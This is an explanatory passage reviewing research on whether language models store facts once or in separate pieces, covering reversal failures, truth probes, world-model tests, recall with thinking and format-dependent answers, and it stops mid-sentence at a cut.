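# Context-dependent and mutually inconsistent knowledge inside language models

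## Stored knowledge, context, and what a single world model would require

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It learns to produce a great many facts, and many users treat it as a reference work. But unlike an encyclopedia, whose contents stay the same however the reader phrases a question, a model can answer correctly and then give a conflicting answer when someone reverses the question, rewords it, sets it in a story or puts it to a character the model is playing. Researchers disagree about what such conflicts reveal. Part of the disagreement is about what it would mean for a model to have one consistent picture of the world.

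### One fact, asked five ways

Take the fact that Paris is the capital of France. A user can ask for it in at least these ways:

- as a sentence to complete: "The capital of France is"
- as a question: "What is the capital of France?"
- as a statement to judge: "Paris is the capital of France. True or false?"
- in reverse: "Paris is the capital of which country?"
- as a question to a character: the user sets up a novel in which a flood has driven the French government to Lyon for good, and asks a minister in that novel where the capital is.

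The first four all concern the same state of affairs in the real world. If a model completes the sentence with "Paris" and then judges the statement false, it has contradicted itself. The same goes for a model that names Paris in reply to the question and then assigns Paris to Belgium. An "I don't know" in reply to the reverse question is milder: no two answers clash, but the model has failed to produce a fact that it produces when asked the other way round. (The reversal curse is a failure of this kind: a model trained on "A is B" does not produce A when given B.)

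The minister's "Lyon" contradicts nothing, because the question is now about the world of the novel, where "Paris" would be wrong. A contradiction would arise if the user left the story, asked plainly for the capital of France and still got "Lyon". Some cases in between are hard to judge. If a geography teacher in an otherwise realistic story says "Lyon", the model may be portraying a bad teacher or may have made a mistake, and the answer alone is not enough to tell which.

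Reversal needs some care too, because many facts have a single answer in one direction only. The Eiffel Tower is in France, but "Which landmark is in France?" has thousands of right answers, and a model that names the Louvre is correct. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test from Wikipedia articles with questions in both directions, and they discarded a fact if any question about it was ambiguous or had several answers. Of 5,000 candidate facts, 2,150 passed this and the other checks.

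### Weights, activations and context

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that in each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small neural network transforms the vector at each position. The model computes a probability for every possible next token from the vector at the last position in the last layer. After "The capital of France is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Paris" and next to none on "banana". The software picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

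The vectors that the model computes along the way are its activations, and they exist only while it processes a particular text. The weights, the billions of numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, persist between texts. To set the weights, developers give the model the beginning of a passage, compare its prediction with the token that follows, and adjust the weights slightly to make that token more probable next time. They repeat this over a large part of the internet, in a phase called pretraining. This procedure favours weights that predict "Paris" after many different openings, but it doesn't explicitly require a record of the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The weights might produce those predictions using one record or several.

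Finetuning is further training on a narrower body of text or on ratings of the model's own answers. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant. In one common method, people rate several answers to the same prompt, and training then makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely.

A model's parametric knowledge is the information it can produce from its trained weights without finding it in the prompt. Its context is the text it receives when it is used, including instructions, documents and earlier turns of the conversation. If a user writes that France's capital has moved to Lyon, the model can answer accordingly, but its weights do not change, so the next conversation starts without that information unless someone supplies it again.

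Thinking, also known as chain of thought, is intermediate text that a model generates before its final answer. Since this text becomes part of the model's context, the model can write down one fact and use it as a cue for another. To answer a reverse question about Paris, for example, it might list countries and their capitals until a pair fits. A right answer may then come from inference or an educated guess, so it doesn't clearly show that the model had stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues therefore switch thinking off when they test whether a model encodes a fact. By their definition, a model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one context that resembles the training text, such as the original article cut off just before the answer. It knows the fact only if it passes all four questions, two direct and two reverse. It passes a question if more than half of the gradable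 answers from eight attempts are right. Recall, the step from encoding a fact to knowing it, means producing the encoded fact when asked for it in other ways. A model can therefore encode a fact and still answer only some questions about it correctly.

### Reading truth from activations

A model's answers and its activations are both evidence about what knowledge it holds, and anyone with the weights can record the activations. A truth probe is a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones from the activations alone. If the probe is linear, it computes just a weighted sum of them. Researchers run a few hundred or a few thousand labelled statements through the model, save the activations at some layer, fit the probe on most of them and test it on the rest. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), for example, uses an 80–20 split and finds the highest accuracy in the middle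 layers.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions. Suppose there were only two, and that four statements produced the invented values below.

| Statement | Activation | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (4, 1) | 3 |
| Tokyo is in Japan | (6, 3) | 7 |
| Paris is in Japan | (1, 2) | −7 |
| Tokyo is in France | (3, 4) | −3 |

The simplest method, from Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), subtracts the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones. Here the false statements average (2, 3) and the true ones (5, 2), so the "truth direction" is (3, −1). The midpoint between the averages is (3.5, 2.5). The score of any activation (a, b) is 3(a − 3.5) − (b − 2.5), and the probe classes a positive score as true. If a new statement, "Rome is in Italy", gives the activation (4, 2), its score is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2. The logistic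 function, which converts any score to a number between 0 and 1, turns this into about 0.88. This is the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement belongs with the true ones, not a confidence that the model has expressed.

So far this is only a correlation, and it may be with something other than truth. In Marks and Tegmark's statements about which country a city is in, truth correlated strongly (r = 0.85) with the probability the model assigned to the text, so a probe trained on those statements alone might be tracking probability. A high score also doesn't show that later layers use the direction. To test that, researchers change the activation and observe the output. For example, adding (3, −1) to the activation of "Paris is in Japan" gives (4, 1), the activation of "Paris is in France". If the model now labels the false statement true, the direction plays a part in its judgement,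 whereas if it still answers "false", the direction is a by-product.

Marks and Tegmark did this with models of the LLaMA-2 family, which are now several generations old. They shifted the activations of statements about the meaning of Spanish words and scored the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the model labels falsehoods true as confidently as it labels real truths. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-averages direction, taken from statements about cities and their negations, scored 0.85. A direction fitted to the same statements by logistic regression, a more common way to train a probe, scored 0.33. Both probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so directions with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how much the model uses them.

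The gap can be wider still. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, fitted probes that predict people's birth years from the activations of Llama-2-7B. They then took the component of the activation along the probe's direction from one person and put it in the place of another's, to see whether the model's predicted decade of birth would follow. An ordinary least-squares probe had the smallest prediction error, as it must on the data used to fit it, but swapping along its direction had no more effect than doing nothing. A probe with a penalty on large weights predicted less exactly, and its direction cut the error of the swap by about half. The explanation lies in a formula. Along each principal direction of the activations, the probe's weight is

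w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance with the birth year, σ² the variance of the activations along that direction, n the number of examples and λ the size of the penalty. With λ = 0, a direction that hardly varies at all can receive an enormous weight on the strength of a tiny chance covariance.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a probe on the model Minerva-7B that distinguished true premises from false ones with an accuracy of 0.77. In 25 prompts where the model had suppressed the correct answer, removing the probe's direction never restored it, while removing the direction of the false answer's token restored it in 11.

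Even a successful intervention shows an effect only on the task tested. Marks and Tegmark measured the model's output of the labels TRUE and FALSE, so their result leaves open whether the same direction affects the model's output when it answers "Paris" to an open question.

### World models and local world models

A representation of truth is a special case of a world model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines the term for a network whose input comes from a world, as text comes from events and people. The network's activations contain a world model if a simple function of them, such as a linear probe, gives a simplified description of the world's state. In symbols, φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))) for each state of the world w, where φ simplifies the world, α turns it into input, f₁ computes the activations from that input and g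 is the probe. Both φ and g have to be simple, since a complicated enough g could itself do all the modelling.

Their example is a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons turned out to track the review's sentiment. Here the world includes the reviewer's mood, φ is a human reader's judgment of that mood, and g returns the neuron's value.

Li and colleagues add conditions to rule out trivial cases. A world model is learned if no equally simple function could have extracted it straight from the input. It is emergent if no equally simple function could extract it from the output, which means the task did not force the network to have it. It is causal if changing it changes the output in a predictable way. The sentiment neuron passed the causal test, because the network wrote negative reviews when researchers held the neuron at zero and positive ones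 when they held it at one. Only causal world models matter for conflicting answers, since these are the internal representations of how things are that the model uses to produce its answers.

This definition concerns the network's internals, and accurate predictions alone do not satisfy it. A program could predict every next position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, but it would be odd to say the table contains a model of the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, instead test whether a network's outputs fit one underlying system of states and transitions. Accuracy on ordinary questions is not enough to pass this test either. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding of the world* describes one of the group's networks, which gave near-perfect driving directions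 in New York even though the map implicit in its routes contained many streets that do not exist. Its performance collapsed when the researchers closed some streets.

A local world model is one for which the two routes agree only over part of the world. (The benchmark *PragWorld* (2025) uses the term for the situation that a conversation describes.) Li and colleagues' example is a language model tuned on descriptions of actions in a small, closed domain. Its activations tracked the state of that domain, but there was no evidence that this representation had any effect when the text was about something else. Li and colleagues speculate, without an experiment, that local models are the most that anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems. A later result in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives this some support. Interventions on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters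 steered answers better along domain-specific truth directions than along general ones, though the average effect was small. A network may also mix a world model with rules of thumb, as one trained on moves in the board game Othello seems to do.

### What "one world model" may require

The claim that a language model has a single world model can imply at least three requirements, and people who argue about the claim do not always have the same one in mind.

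Database designers require each fact to have one stored representation. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) calls this a "single source of truth", meaning that every query about a fact draws on the same entry, whether it asks for a completion, an open answer, a choice among options or a verdict on a statement. This is practical because when a country moves its capital, somebody can correct one entry and every answer changes.

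Consistency is a property of a model's behaviour. In discussing what would count as a belief in a language model, Herrmann and Levinstein ask that sentences with the same content get the same verdict, so a model should accept both "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", or neither. A model that named Lyon in every format would be consistent even though it was wrong. Its repeated error would be stronger evidence of a single store of knowledge than a repeated correct answer, because separate stores can easily contain the same truth but will seldom contain the same mistake. Wolfram and Schein (2025) looked for such evidence in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*. The older model gpt-4o repeated its mistakes across phrasings and languages, but substantially different prompts that relied on the same information often produced inconsistent results.

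Using knowledge wherever it is relevant takes more than answering quiz questions correctly. A language model might name Paris in all four factual formats and then plan a train journey to Lyon for a user who wants to visit the French foreign ministry. The requirement still allows different world models for different purposes. In his essay *LLMs Don’t Have a Coherent Model of the World*, David Manheim points out that nobody chooses a restaurant by simulating it at the level of quantum physics, and that biologists reason about hormones without working through the chemistry. People switch models all the time. Manheim thinks language models lack coherence among the models they switch between, which he calls "a bunch of fragments".

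A system can meet any one of these requirements and fail another. Two identical atlases contain consistent information stored in two places, but they will disagree if somebody corrects only one. A card index sorted by country records France and its capital on a single card, but a clerk who can search only by country can't look up Paris to find which country it belongs to. A travel planner might answer every direct question about capitals from one accurate table, but never consult that table when booking trains.

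A model may therefore give conflicting answers about a fact it has stored once, or matching answers about a fact it has stored twice. Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that the second may be true in their own data, since when a fact becomes available in two question formats during training, the model may have acquired it separately for each.

There are three competing explanations for the conflicts. The uneven-access view, which Calderon and colleagues support, is that a model has one body of knowledge but can retrieve a given fact from it for some questions and not others. The separate-pieces view, which Elhelo and colleagues support, is that a model stores the same fact in different places for different kinds of task, so the stored versions can conflict. The persona view builds on *The Persona Selection Model*, in which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) hold that models learn to simulate many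 characters in pretraining and that later training brings out one of them as the assistant. On this view, beliefs belong to whichever character is speaking.

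## The view that there is one store of knowledge with uneven access

On the uneven-access view, a wrong answer is poor evidence about what a model's weights contain, because the model may have stored the fact but failed to retrieve it for that question. Calderon and colleagues distinguish "empty shelves", where the model never stored the fact, from "lost keys", where it did but cannot access it. Their running example is the rock band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may name the club when asked where Oasis first played, but fail to name Oasis when asked which famous band played its first gig there. Both questions may draw on a single store of knowledge that contains the fact, with the model able to retrieve it from the first question but not the second.

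On this view, a model that fails to produce a fact it has stored is like a person with a word on the tip of the tongue, who can recall it after hearing its first sound or thinking about the subject for a while. One way to test this is to give the model help that reveals little or nothing about the fact. If the fact is stored in the weights but hard to reach, such help should often bring it out, and the same help should do much less for facts the model never learned.

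### Encoded facts that plain questions miss

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models, from Google's small open Gemma3-1B up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro, which were frontier models in early 2026. Each fact in their Wikipedia test comes with ten questions. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. Two of the questions test encoding. In one, the model continues the article's opening, which is cut off just after "along with bassist". In the other, it reads the same passage and answers a question about it. Four questions test knowledge without the passage, two asking for the bassist and two for the band. The last four are multiple-choice versions of those.

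A fact therefore counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, and as known only if it passes all four tests. The results on the plain questions, with thinking on and off, sort the facts into five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts in each profile for five of the models.

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
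| Direct recall | yes | without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 56.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 17.9 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | yes | no | 10.9 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | no | no | 1.6 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 23.1 | 85.2 |

Gemini-3-Pro encoded 98 percent of the facts and GPT-5 encoded 95 percent. But with thinking off, Gemini-3-Pro had encoded but failed to recall 26 percent of all the facts, and GPT-5 had encoded but failed to recall 34 percent. Size helps with encoding more than with recall. In the Gemma3 family, going from 1 to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85 percent to 23 percent. Recall failures grew from 13 percent to 32 percent, because a model that encodes more facts has more to fail to recall.

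Models have the most trouble recalling rare facts. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5 percent of facts from the most-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent from the least-read fifth, but the share of encoded facts that it recalled without thinking fell from 84.6 to 63.3 percent. Calderon and colleagues conclude that frontier models encode most obscure facts but often fail to recall them, whereas earlier research had usually attributed these failures to missing knowledge.

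However, the definitions produce part of this gap. Suppose a model had a 90 percent chance of passing each of the six questions about a fact, independently, and the article text gave it no advantage. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99 percent of the facts and know only 0.9⁴ = 66 percent, so about a third would count as encoded but not recalled. Encoding requires one pass out of two, which hides differences between facts, while knowing requires four out of four, which magnifies them. Calderon and colleagues defend the asymmetry by arguing that one success is enough to show that a fact is in the weights, whereas knowledge should hold up when the question changes. That is reasonable as a definition, but it means that the overall gap can't show that article text is especially good at eliciting facts, and that which questions the model fails matters more than the size of the gap.

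Models fail reverse questions more often than direct ones. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 percent of its encoded facts and both reverse questions for 74 percent, and every other model except Gemini-2.5-Flash also did worse in reverse. GPT-5 passed in both directions for 64.6 percent (61.6 out of 95.3). If failures in the two directions were independent, this figure would be 0.829 × 0.74 = 61.3 percent. If GPT-5 had passed the direct questions for every fact whose reverse questions it passed, the figure would be 74 percent. The actual figure is much nearer 61.3, so ease of recall depends mostly on how the fact and the question are paired, rather than on the fact alone. The one-store view can accommodate this, because a model may lose one way of reaching a fact and keep another, but separate records for the two directions would produce the same pattern.

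### Multiple choice and rewording

Models no longer do worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when the questions are multiple choice. Nine of the 13 models did better on the reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

But a model can get around this difficulty when the question is multiple choice. The reverse question about Paterson lists four bands: Love and Money, Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. A model can check each one in the direction it learned, from band to bassist, and pick the one that leads to Paterson. (It can rule out Friends Again because the question already mentions that name.) Similarly, if the clerk whose card index is sorted by country is given four countries, he can pull their cards and see which one has Paris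 on it, but this doesn't mean that he can look up a city.

This objection does little to weaken the one-store view, which requires a single record that can be used to answer both kinds of question. The clerk's card is such a record. The objection does undercut the stronger claim that the models learned the association in both directions.

Each plain question exists in two versions, one close to the article's wording and one as an ordinary user might put it. Calderon and colleagues compared success under the two versions in 104 statistical tests and found no significant effect after correcting for the number of tests. But these tests compare distributions of success, which can match even when a model passes different facts in each wording. If a model passes 80 facts out of 100 in each wording, they may be the same 80 both times, or the overlap may be as small as 60, in which case the wording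 decides the outcome for 40 facts. Distinguishing these cases requires counting the facts that pass in one wording and fail in the other.

The reply is that a fact already has to pass in both wordings to count as known, so any such disagreement can only lower the recall figures. This defends the estimate of how much the models know, but not the claim that phrasing is irrelevant.

### How thinking brings facts back

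With thinking on, GPT-5 recovered 64 percent of the facts that it had encoded but could not otherwise recall, and Gemini-3-Pro recovered 58 percent. Each got only about one in six of the unencoded facts right. Across all the models trained to think, the rate ranged from about 40 to 65 percent for the encoded facts and stayed below 20 percent for the unencoded ones. Thinking also helped most where recall was weakest. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, narrowing the gap from 9 points to 2.

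The tip-of-the-tongue comparison predicts this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. Thinking might only make a model's answers more varied, so that one of the eight attempts happens to be right. In that case the model would not become more consistent, but the models trained to think did. (The larger Gemma3 models, which the researchers only prompted to reason step by step, became less consistent.) Inference is harder to rule out. A model might work out where Oasis first played from what it knows about Manchester's clubs, and a model that hasn't encoded a fact may also lack the facts needed to infer it. Calderon and colleagues prefer recall as the simpler explanation, since none of their facts takes more than one step.

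Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated which part of a model's thinking improves its answers. They first had Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B answer hard factual questions up to 100 times each, and measured how often at least one answer was right. Thinking raised this figure for every model on both question sets, nearly doubling it in some cases. Thinking therefore helped the models produce correct answers that they seldom reached through repeated attempts without it. Questions labelled as needing several steps did not benefit more than simple ones.

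The researchers then replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6 percent without thinking to 26.2 percent with the filler on one question set, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on the other. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain came at least partly from the additional computation that the longer text allows. This is good evidence for the uneven-access view, because the filler contains no information about the answer. But on the first set the benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens and then declined, and no amount of filler matched real thinking.

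Most of the remaining gain came from related facts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name with thinking off, but with thinking on it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with thinking off. The model then named Birendra, but when given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king. Across both question sets, short lists of related facts recovered most of the benefit of thinking. The list of kings probably resembles the text from which the model learned the fact, much as the article's opening does in the encoding test.

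The same mechanism can also lead a model to wrong answers. On the first question set, the final answer was right 41.4 percent of the time when all the facts in the thinking were correct, and 26.4 percent of the time when at least one was false. Some of this difference arises because models tend to get both the facts and the answer wrong on hard questions, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

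Results on newer models suggest that the benefit of thinking varies widely with the task. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) uses 1,094 questions on which documented accounts differ, and tests whether a model recalls every account. The strongest models mostly recalled some verified answer but missed others. In the Qwen3.5 family, thinking raised the rate of complete recall by 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points in models with 9 to 397 billion parameters, and slightly lowered it in the two smallest models.

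Training can also make recall easier. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to strengthen correct answers that the model had produced only rarely. The model then gave those answers reliably without reasoning first. The rewards convey some information, because they mark which of the model's guesses were right. But a correct answer can be rewarded only after the model produces it, so the method works only on facts that the model already produces occasionally.

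### Knowledge that does not reach the output

Some facts may be even harder to access. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) call knowledge hidden if a model's internal computations rank answers better than any score based on its output probabilities. To measure this, they collect many candidate answers to a question and pair every correct answer with every incorrect one. The model's knowledge, K, is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. For the same model, K can differ depending on whether the scores come from its outputs or its activations.

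One question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Two of the six candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", were correct, which gives 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. K is the fraction of these pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Scoring each candidate by the probability that the model Gemma-2-9B would generate it gave K = 3/8. Scoring by the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked to judge the candidate gave K = 5/8. A linear probe on the model's activations ranked all eight pairs correctly, so K = 1.

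The full experiment covered about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, with 1,000 sampled answers to each. It used three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, all now several generations old. The probe had a K on average 40 percent higher than the best output-based score did, but the gap ranged from 14 percent for Llama-3-8B to 57 percent for Gemma-2-9B. For 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The probe can't have done this by favouring answers the model was likely to generate, because that would have put the true answer near the bottom.

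As with the truth probes discussed earlier, a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe picks up. The experiment also doesn't directly address conflicts between questions. The definition of K averages over all phrasings of a question, but the researchers used only one phrasing of each to save computation. A model that ranks answers well but generates them badly might have one store with poor access, or it might use different knowledge for judging and answering.

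Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, used a behavioural test instead of a probe. They gave 16 open models the first token of the right answer and let them continue. On English questions with answers at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. Giving a random first token instead lowered accuracy.

The cue may let a model guess an answer it doesn't know, just as someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" can guess Paris. Sok and colleagues therefore compared each correct first token with an incorrect one that began an answer of the same type and had a similar probability under the model. They used only questions where the correct start was not among the model's own likely candidates. If the cue were merely a hint, the model should continue "L" for London as confidently as "P"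 for Paris. Four models continued the correct start more confidently in 60 to 67 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. So the models had some knowledge of these answers, but a good part of the improvement on such questions may still come from guessing. A model also could not easily find the correct start by itself. When Llama-3.1-8B tried 36 possible first characters, it was usually more confident in its own wrong beginning than in the correct one.

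*LUMOS* (2026) compares facts that were in the models' training data with facts that were not. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters showed a gap between what they encoded and what they expressed, but only for facts in the training data. This makes it less likely that the gap merely reflects an ability to recognize plausible answers, and it supports the paper's conclusion that the models fail to express knowledge they have. The gap narrowed with scale.

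### A shared map of places and dates

The evidence so far concerns individual facts, but an older result suggests that some kinds of knowledge have a common organization. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 models and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. In the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the predictions accounted for 91 percent of the variation in location among places not used to fit the probes. Asking for the coordinates in the prompt made almost no difference to the probes' accuracy.

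The model largely represents different types of place, such as cities and lakes, on a shared map, rather than in separate schemes that the probe combines. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out a whole type of place while fitting the probe, the error rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. They found the same kind of structure for the dates of historical figures, artworks and news headlines. In the smallest model, they could also change the predicted decade of a famous song, film or book by fixing the value of a single neuron.

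Gurnee and Tegmark point out weaknesses in the map. A model might represent only which country a place is in, leaving the probe to learn where the countries are. When they left an entire country out of the probe's training data, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, and the probe tended to get the country's direction right but not its exact position. Putting ten random tokens before a name also made the predictions noticeably worse. The fact that many kinds of places share a map doesn't prove that the model uses it for every question about a place. The model could use the map to estimate distances and other information to answer questions about capitals.

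### Does one successful context show one store?

A more basic problem with the definition of encoding is that it requires success in only one context. Suppose a model needs separate records of a fact for continuing articles and for answering questions, and has only the first. It would pass the encoding test and fail the plain questions, as would a model with a single record that is hard to reach. Calderon and colleagues' profiles don't distinguish the two cases.

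The best reply comes from an experiment that controlled what a model had learned. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, on the capitals of 1,000 fictional countries. One copy saw each fact only as a statement, such as "The capital of A is B." The other also saw it in four other forms, including a question and a line of dialogue. Both copies then learned 1,000 new capitals from identical statements. Afterwards, each could correctly complete "The capital of X is" for more than 99 percent of the new facts tested. When given "- Capital of X:", a form neither copy had seen in training, the first copy never produced the capital, while the second produced it 97.7 percent of the time.

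The new facts had appeared only as statements, so the second copy could not have learned a separate version of them for lists. It had learned how to respond to list prompts from other facts, and it applied this to the new ones. This worked even when the earlier facts were false. The model still retrieved 64 percent of the new capitals from the list form when the first stage had paired every country with another country's capital, and 90 percent when that stage had taught currencies.

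Jang and colleagues then tested whether they could correct the model's failure on the list prompt. To the activation just before the answer, they added a single direction computed by comparing prompts such as "The value of X is" and "The value of X:". Accuracy on the list prompt rose from 0 to 92.1 percent. Nothing in this direction concerns capitals, so the capital must already have been in the weights, and the change made it available. Conversely, putting the list prompt's activation into the statement prompt cut accuracy from 99.7 to 2.3 percent.

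For these facts, one record served several forms of request, and access to it could be switched on and off. It is less clear how far this extends, because the models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters and learned invented facts under tight control. The second copy scored only 16.5 percent on "X's capital is", so practice with some forms doesn't give access through all of them. All eight test prompts also went from country to capital, so the tests didn't cover reverse questions or true-or-false judgements. In pretraining, a large model is exposed to a real capital in thousands of sentences of many kinds, which gives it many chances to learn the same fact more than once.

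Studies of how models retrieve ordinary facts have not settled whether each fact is stored once or several times. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) looks for the smallest set of layers that has to process a name before the model can produce a given fact about it. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B often had more than one such set for the same fact. The sets could be different routes to one record, or each could lead to a separate record.

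## The view that knowledge is stored in separate pieces

On the separate-pieces view, a model that answers "Paris" to an open question and then picks "Lyon" from a list has used different information each time. Better retrieval would not reconcile the two answers, because both pieces of information would still be in the weights. The view has a broad version, about whole subjects, and a narrow version, about single facts.

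David Manheim makes a case for the broad version in *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World*, arguing that language models switch between models of the world that don't fit together. He thinks people are better at choosing which model of the world to use. Suppose a physics test gives the mass, volume, temperature, velocity and position of a falling object and asks how much energy it will transfer to the ground. A good student recognizes a ballistics problem and ignores the temperature, while a weak one looks for any equation that contains some of the listed quantities. According to Manheim, a language model switches between models of the world in response to the wording of a conversation and gives no warning that it has done so.

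One of Manheim's examples is the bludger, a flying ball in the Harry Potter books. He suspects that a language model that can calculate a bludger's kinetic energy has no clear boundary between fantasy and reality. A physicist objected in a comment that GPT-3.5's answer had explicitly placed the ball in the Harry Potter universe, and that a physicist might well have answered the same way. The commenter blamed factual errors on finetuning with human ratings, because a model learns to guess if raters prefer an attempt to an admission of ignorance. Manheim conceded that his account doesn't explain everything. He attributed some invented citations to models writing one token at a time, which means they can't take back a claim that turns out to need a reference.

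Finetuning that rewards guessing could explain why a model makes up an answer when it doesn't know the right one. It explains contradictions less well, because in those cases the model has the right answer but gives it to only one of two equivalent questions. It also can't explain the incoherence that researchers had found by 2024 in networks without such finetuning.

### Taxi routes and the map behind them

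Vafa and colleagues trained networks from scratch, without human ratings, to predict the next turn in taxi rides through Manhattan. Each training ride consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. The shortest-route network found the true shortest route for 97 percent of new pairs of intersections.

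But legal turns are weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which play continues until the grid is full. If each column holds 1,000 disks, a program that picks columns at random, without checking the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions. They therefore devised a stricter test, called compression, which uses two routes to the same intersection with the same destination. The legal continuations don't depend on how the taxi got there, so a network with a single map should accept the same ones after both routes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the shortest-route network scored 0.10, the altered-length network 0.05 and the random-walk network 0.50.

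The researchers also tested detours by overriding some of the networks' turns. When they overrode one turn in ten, fewer than a tenth of the shortest-route network's rides remained valid, while the random-walk network still completed at least half of its rides when they overrode three turns in four. But the map implied by the random-walk network's routes contained nonexistent streets and was far worse than one drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate, so the researchers concluded that the network's own map was incoherent.

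In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate map inside the random-walk network. For 99.6 percent of intersections, they could tell from the activations, with at least 90 percent accuracy, whether the taxi was there. When they edited the activations to move the taxi's represented position next to its destination, the network chose the right final turn from the new position in 93 percent of 200 test cases. It never chose that turn without the edit. Their probes also identified where a turn leads for 89 percent of legal turns at intersections not used to fit the probes.

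The network's difficulty was keeping track of its position on this map. It represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activation. The signal for the true intersection weakens late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, which rarely happens in the training data. The pattern for another intersection can then become stronger, and the network may make a turn that would be legal only elsewhere. Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 percent. Beckmann and colleagues also examined 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. The activations after both routes indicated the correct shared intersection in every pair, including the 94 that had failed the test.

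So this network had one map but could not always access it equally well, although its outputs had suggested otherwise. By the same measure, the networks trained on shortest routes had much poorer maps. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7 percent of intersections in the shortest-route network and 17.1 percent in the altered-length one, and their probes recovered less than a quarter of the streets. How bad these maps look depends on the measure, however, since Vafa and colleagues' probes had found the current intersection in more than 90 percent of cases even for these networks. Random walks may have taught the network a map when shortest routes did not because a random walk can pass through an intersection on the way to almost anywhere.

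Vafa and colleagues also tested language models, using only their outputs. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle about seating three people but scored only 0.21 for compression, which here meant treating two sets of clues alike if they allowed the same seatings. Given what Beckmann and colleagues found in the taxi network, such a score can't show whether a model has an incoherent picture or has trouble using a coherent one.

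### One fact in six formats

Elhelo and colleagues tested the narrow version of the view using both model outputs and model internals. They took 230 facts of five kinds, including capitals, official languages and the instruments musicians play, and wrote ten wordings for each of six question formats. The formats were sentence completion, open questions, verification (judging a statement true or false), fill in the blank, multiple choice with four options, and negative multiple choice, which asks, for example, which of two cities is *not* the capital of France.

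The developers of the OLMo 3 models published copies saved throughout training, which allowed Elhelo and colleagues to see when each fact became available in each format. Suppose all formats draw on one record. Once the model can give France's capital in any format, and can handle multiple choice in general, it should also be able to pick Paris from a list. In symbols,

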